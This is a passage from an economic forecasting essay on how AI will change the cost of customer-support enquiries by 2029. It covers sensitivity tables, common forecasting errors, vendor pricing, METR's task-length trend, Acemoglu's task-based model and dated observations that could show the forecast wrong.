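| Price of an AI resolution | $7.13 | $8.26 | $1.13 |
| Saving from AI help for agents | $7.17 | $7.83 | $0.66 |
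| AI upkeep | $7.33 | $7.83 | $0.50 |
| Growth in pay | $7.32 | $7.68 | $0.36 |

The share of enquiries that AI resolves matters about three times as much as the price per resolution, and an experience curve fitted to token prices contains no information about that share. A forecaster with a week to work on this should spend most of it reading chat logs to find out which enquiries still need a person, and why.

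### Errors that spoil such forecasts

Most of the common errors make the forecast too cheap.

| Error | What it does here | Forecast cost comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting that AI takes the easy enquiries first | The middle case becomes $6.81 instead of $7.50 | Too low |
| Comparing prices after the product has changed | Can hide a saving or invent one | Too high or too low |
| Treating a promotional price as permanent | If $0.99 became $2, the middle case would be $8.26 | Too low |
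| Fitting the slope to the best few years | Extending Fin's recent record gives $2.75 | Too low |
| Ignoring costs that customers bear | Ten wasted minutes at $15 an hour add $2.50 | Too low for society, right for the company |

Gartner's benchmarks show how a changing product can distort a cost trend. In 2019 Gartner put self-service at about 10 cents per contact, and Moncus gave $1.84 in 2024. The difference shouldn't be read as an 18-fold rise in cost, because the first figure is an average for channels such as websites and apps, the second is a median, and the tools had changed. The unit of sale changes too. In May 2025 Salesforce (2025) was charging 10 cents for each action its AI took, so a task with five actions cost 50 cents. Its later price of $2 per resolution might be more or less expensive, depending on how many actions an enquiry needs and how many attempts fail. Under the newer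 plan, Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer asks for a human.

The slope error is easy to make because Fin's record looks regular. The share of conversations Fin failed to resolve fell from 44% to 24% in 16 months, a pace that halves it about every 18 months. At that pace, only 5 or 6% would remain unresolved by December 2029. Applying this projection to every American company produces the $2.75 figure. That figure can't be ruled out, but it relies on the best-known vendor's best period, as measured by the vendor, and assumes that everyone else will catch up.

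A company's accounts don't include the costs it shifts onto customers. ContactBabel found that 25% of callers had already tried and failed to solve their problem online. ITPro reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expects human service to become a luxury that customers pay for. If that happens, Klarna's support costs would fall partly because some customers were paying extra for human service.

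### What experts add

Gartner predicts that AI support will become more expensive, with a resolution costing more than $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore human agents cost per resolution. It expects vendors to stop subsidising prices and harder enquiries to use more tokens. Gartner also forecasts much lower running costs for providers, and the two forecasts are consistent only if each resolution uses far more AI or vendors raise their margins a great deal. If an AI resolution cost $3, an enquiry in the middle case would cost $9.01, slightly more than it does now.

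Experts are more useful on things that no price record contains. Gartner predicts that rules guaranteeing access to a human will raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. If we add that increase to the middle case, people would handle about 72% of chats instead of 55%, and a settled enquiry would cost $8.56, which would eliminate nearly all of the saving.

Broad surveys of AI researchers help less. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116, a 69-year difference due to the wording of the question. Published experience-curve forecasts of energy costs have also tended to be more accurate than experts' forecasts.

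### Trends in task length

Another method forecasts what AI will be able to do, then asks which jobs that covers. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software task at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In symbols,

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/7)

where H₀ is the length at the start and t is the number of months since then. Three years is just over five doublings, or a 35-fold increase.

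This is a poor guide to the cost of ordinary support. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about 50 minutes with 50% success, and the average chat was shorter than that in both Taobao trials and at the American software firm. If length were the obstacle, AI should have been settling about half of all enquiries by then. Companies want a higher success rate, but METR found that requiring 80% shortened the tasks only about fivefold, to roughly ten minutes, which is still longer than a Taobao chat. More likely obstacles, none of which arise in METR's software tasks, are access to customers' accounts, permission to give refunds, incomplete help documents and customers who want a person.

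Task length could still show when AI might take on long enquiries, such as a disputed delivery that takes an agent four hours over several days. These enquiries cost the most, and the middle case assumes that people handle all of them.

### Task-based economic models

Daron Acemoglu used a different kind of model in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI changes by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those (4.6% of all tasks) within ten years. The saving was 27% of labour costs, or about 14% of total costs. Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving on total costs gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade.

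Acemoglu's 27% saving is an average of results from two experiments, one on writing and the other an early version of the Brynjolfsson support study. In both, AI assisted workers without replacing them. When AI settles an enquiry alone, the cost falls from $5.85 to 99 cents, a saving of 83%. If Acemoglu's adoption and savings figures applied to support, with every chat exposed to AI, labour costs would fall by only 6% in ten years. The middle case here has a larger fall in three years, almost entirely because it assumes AI replaces some human answers outright.

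Acemoglu's critics make similar points about the whole economy. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other published estimates into the same formula and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Others object that he leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu considered such effects but doubted they would be large within ten years. The dispute is over the numbers that go into the formula, which is hard to fault as accounting. The support evidence suggests his savings figure is too low wherever AI can finish the job.

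Acemoglu's method shows how much a saving in one service matters overall, which a forecast for that service alone does not. Moncus reports that companies spend a median of only 0.7% of revenue on customer service. If the middle case came true and companies passed on the whole saving, their prices would fall by about 0.1%.

### Observations that would show the forecast wrong

A useful test is one the forecast could fail. In 2025 Gartner predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. That could come true even if those companies had cut their support costs by 90%, so it is a weak test of a cost forecast. The table below lists tests that are harder to pass. Each has a date, and the last two columns show results that would fall outside the forecast's range.

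| Date | Observation | Middle case | AI is cutting costs faster than forecast | AI is cutting costs more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | Fin's list price per outcome | $0.99 | Below $0.50 | Above $2 |
| 2028 | Share of US web chats without a human agent, in ContactBabel's survey | 36% | Above 53% | Below 23% |
| End of 2028 | Repeat contacts within seven days, in a new trial like the one on Taobao | 40% | Below 35% | Above 45% |
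| 2029 | Cost of a human-handled web chat, in the same survey | $6.82 | Below $5.85 | Above $8 |
| 31 December 2029 | Cost per settled enquiry, from companies' own records | $7.50 | Below $4.04 | Above $11.08 |

The second row is the most informative because it tracks the input that matters most, and its result arrives a year before the forecast ends. A low Fin price would be weak evidence by itself because it barely changes the total.

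The naive forecast could be shown to be wrong sooner. It predicts that a settled enquiry will cost 76 cents in December 2028, while the middle case predicts about $7.90. If typical companies are paying less than about $2.45 by then, the naive forecast will be closer in percentage terms, and forecasters should give token prices far more weight than they get here.
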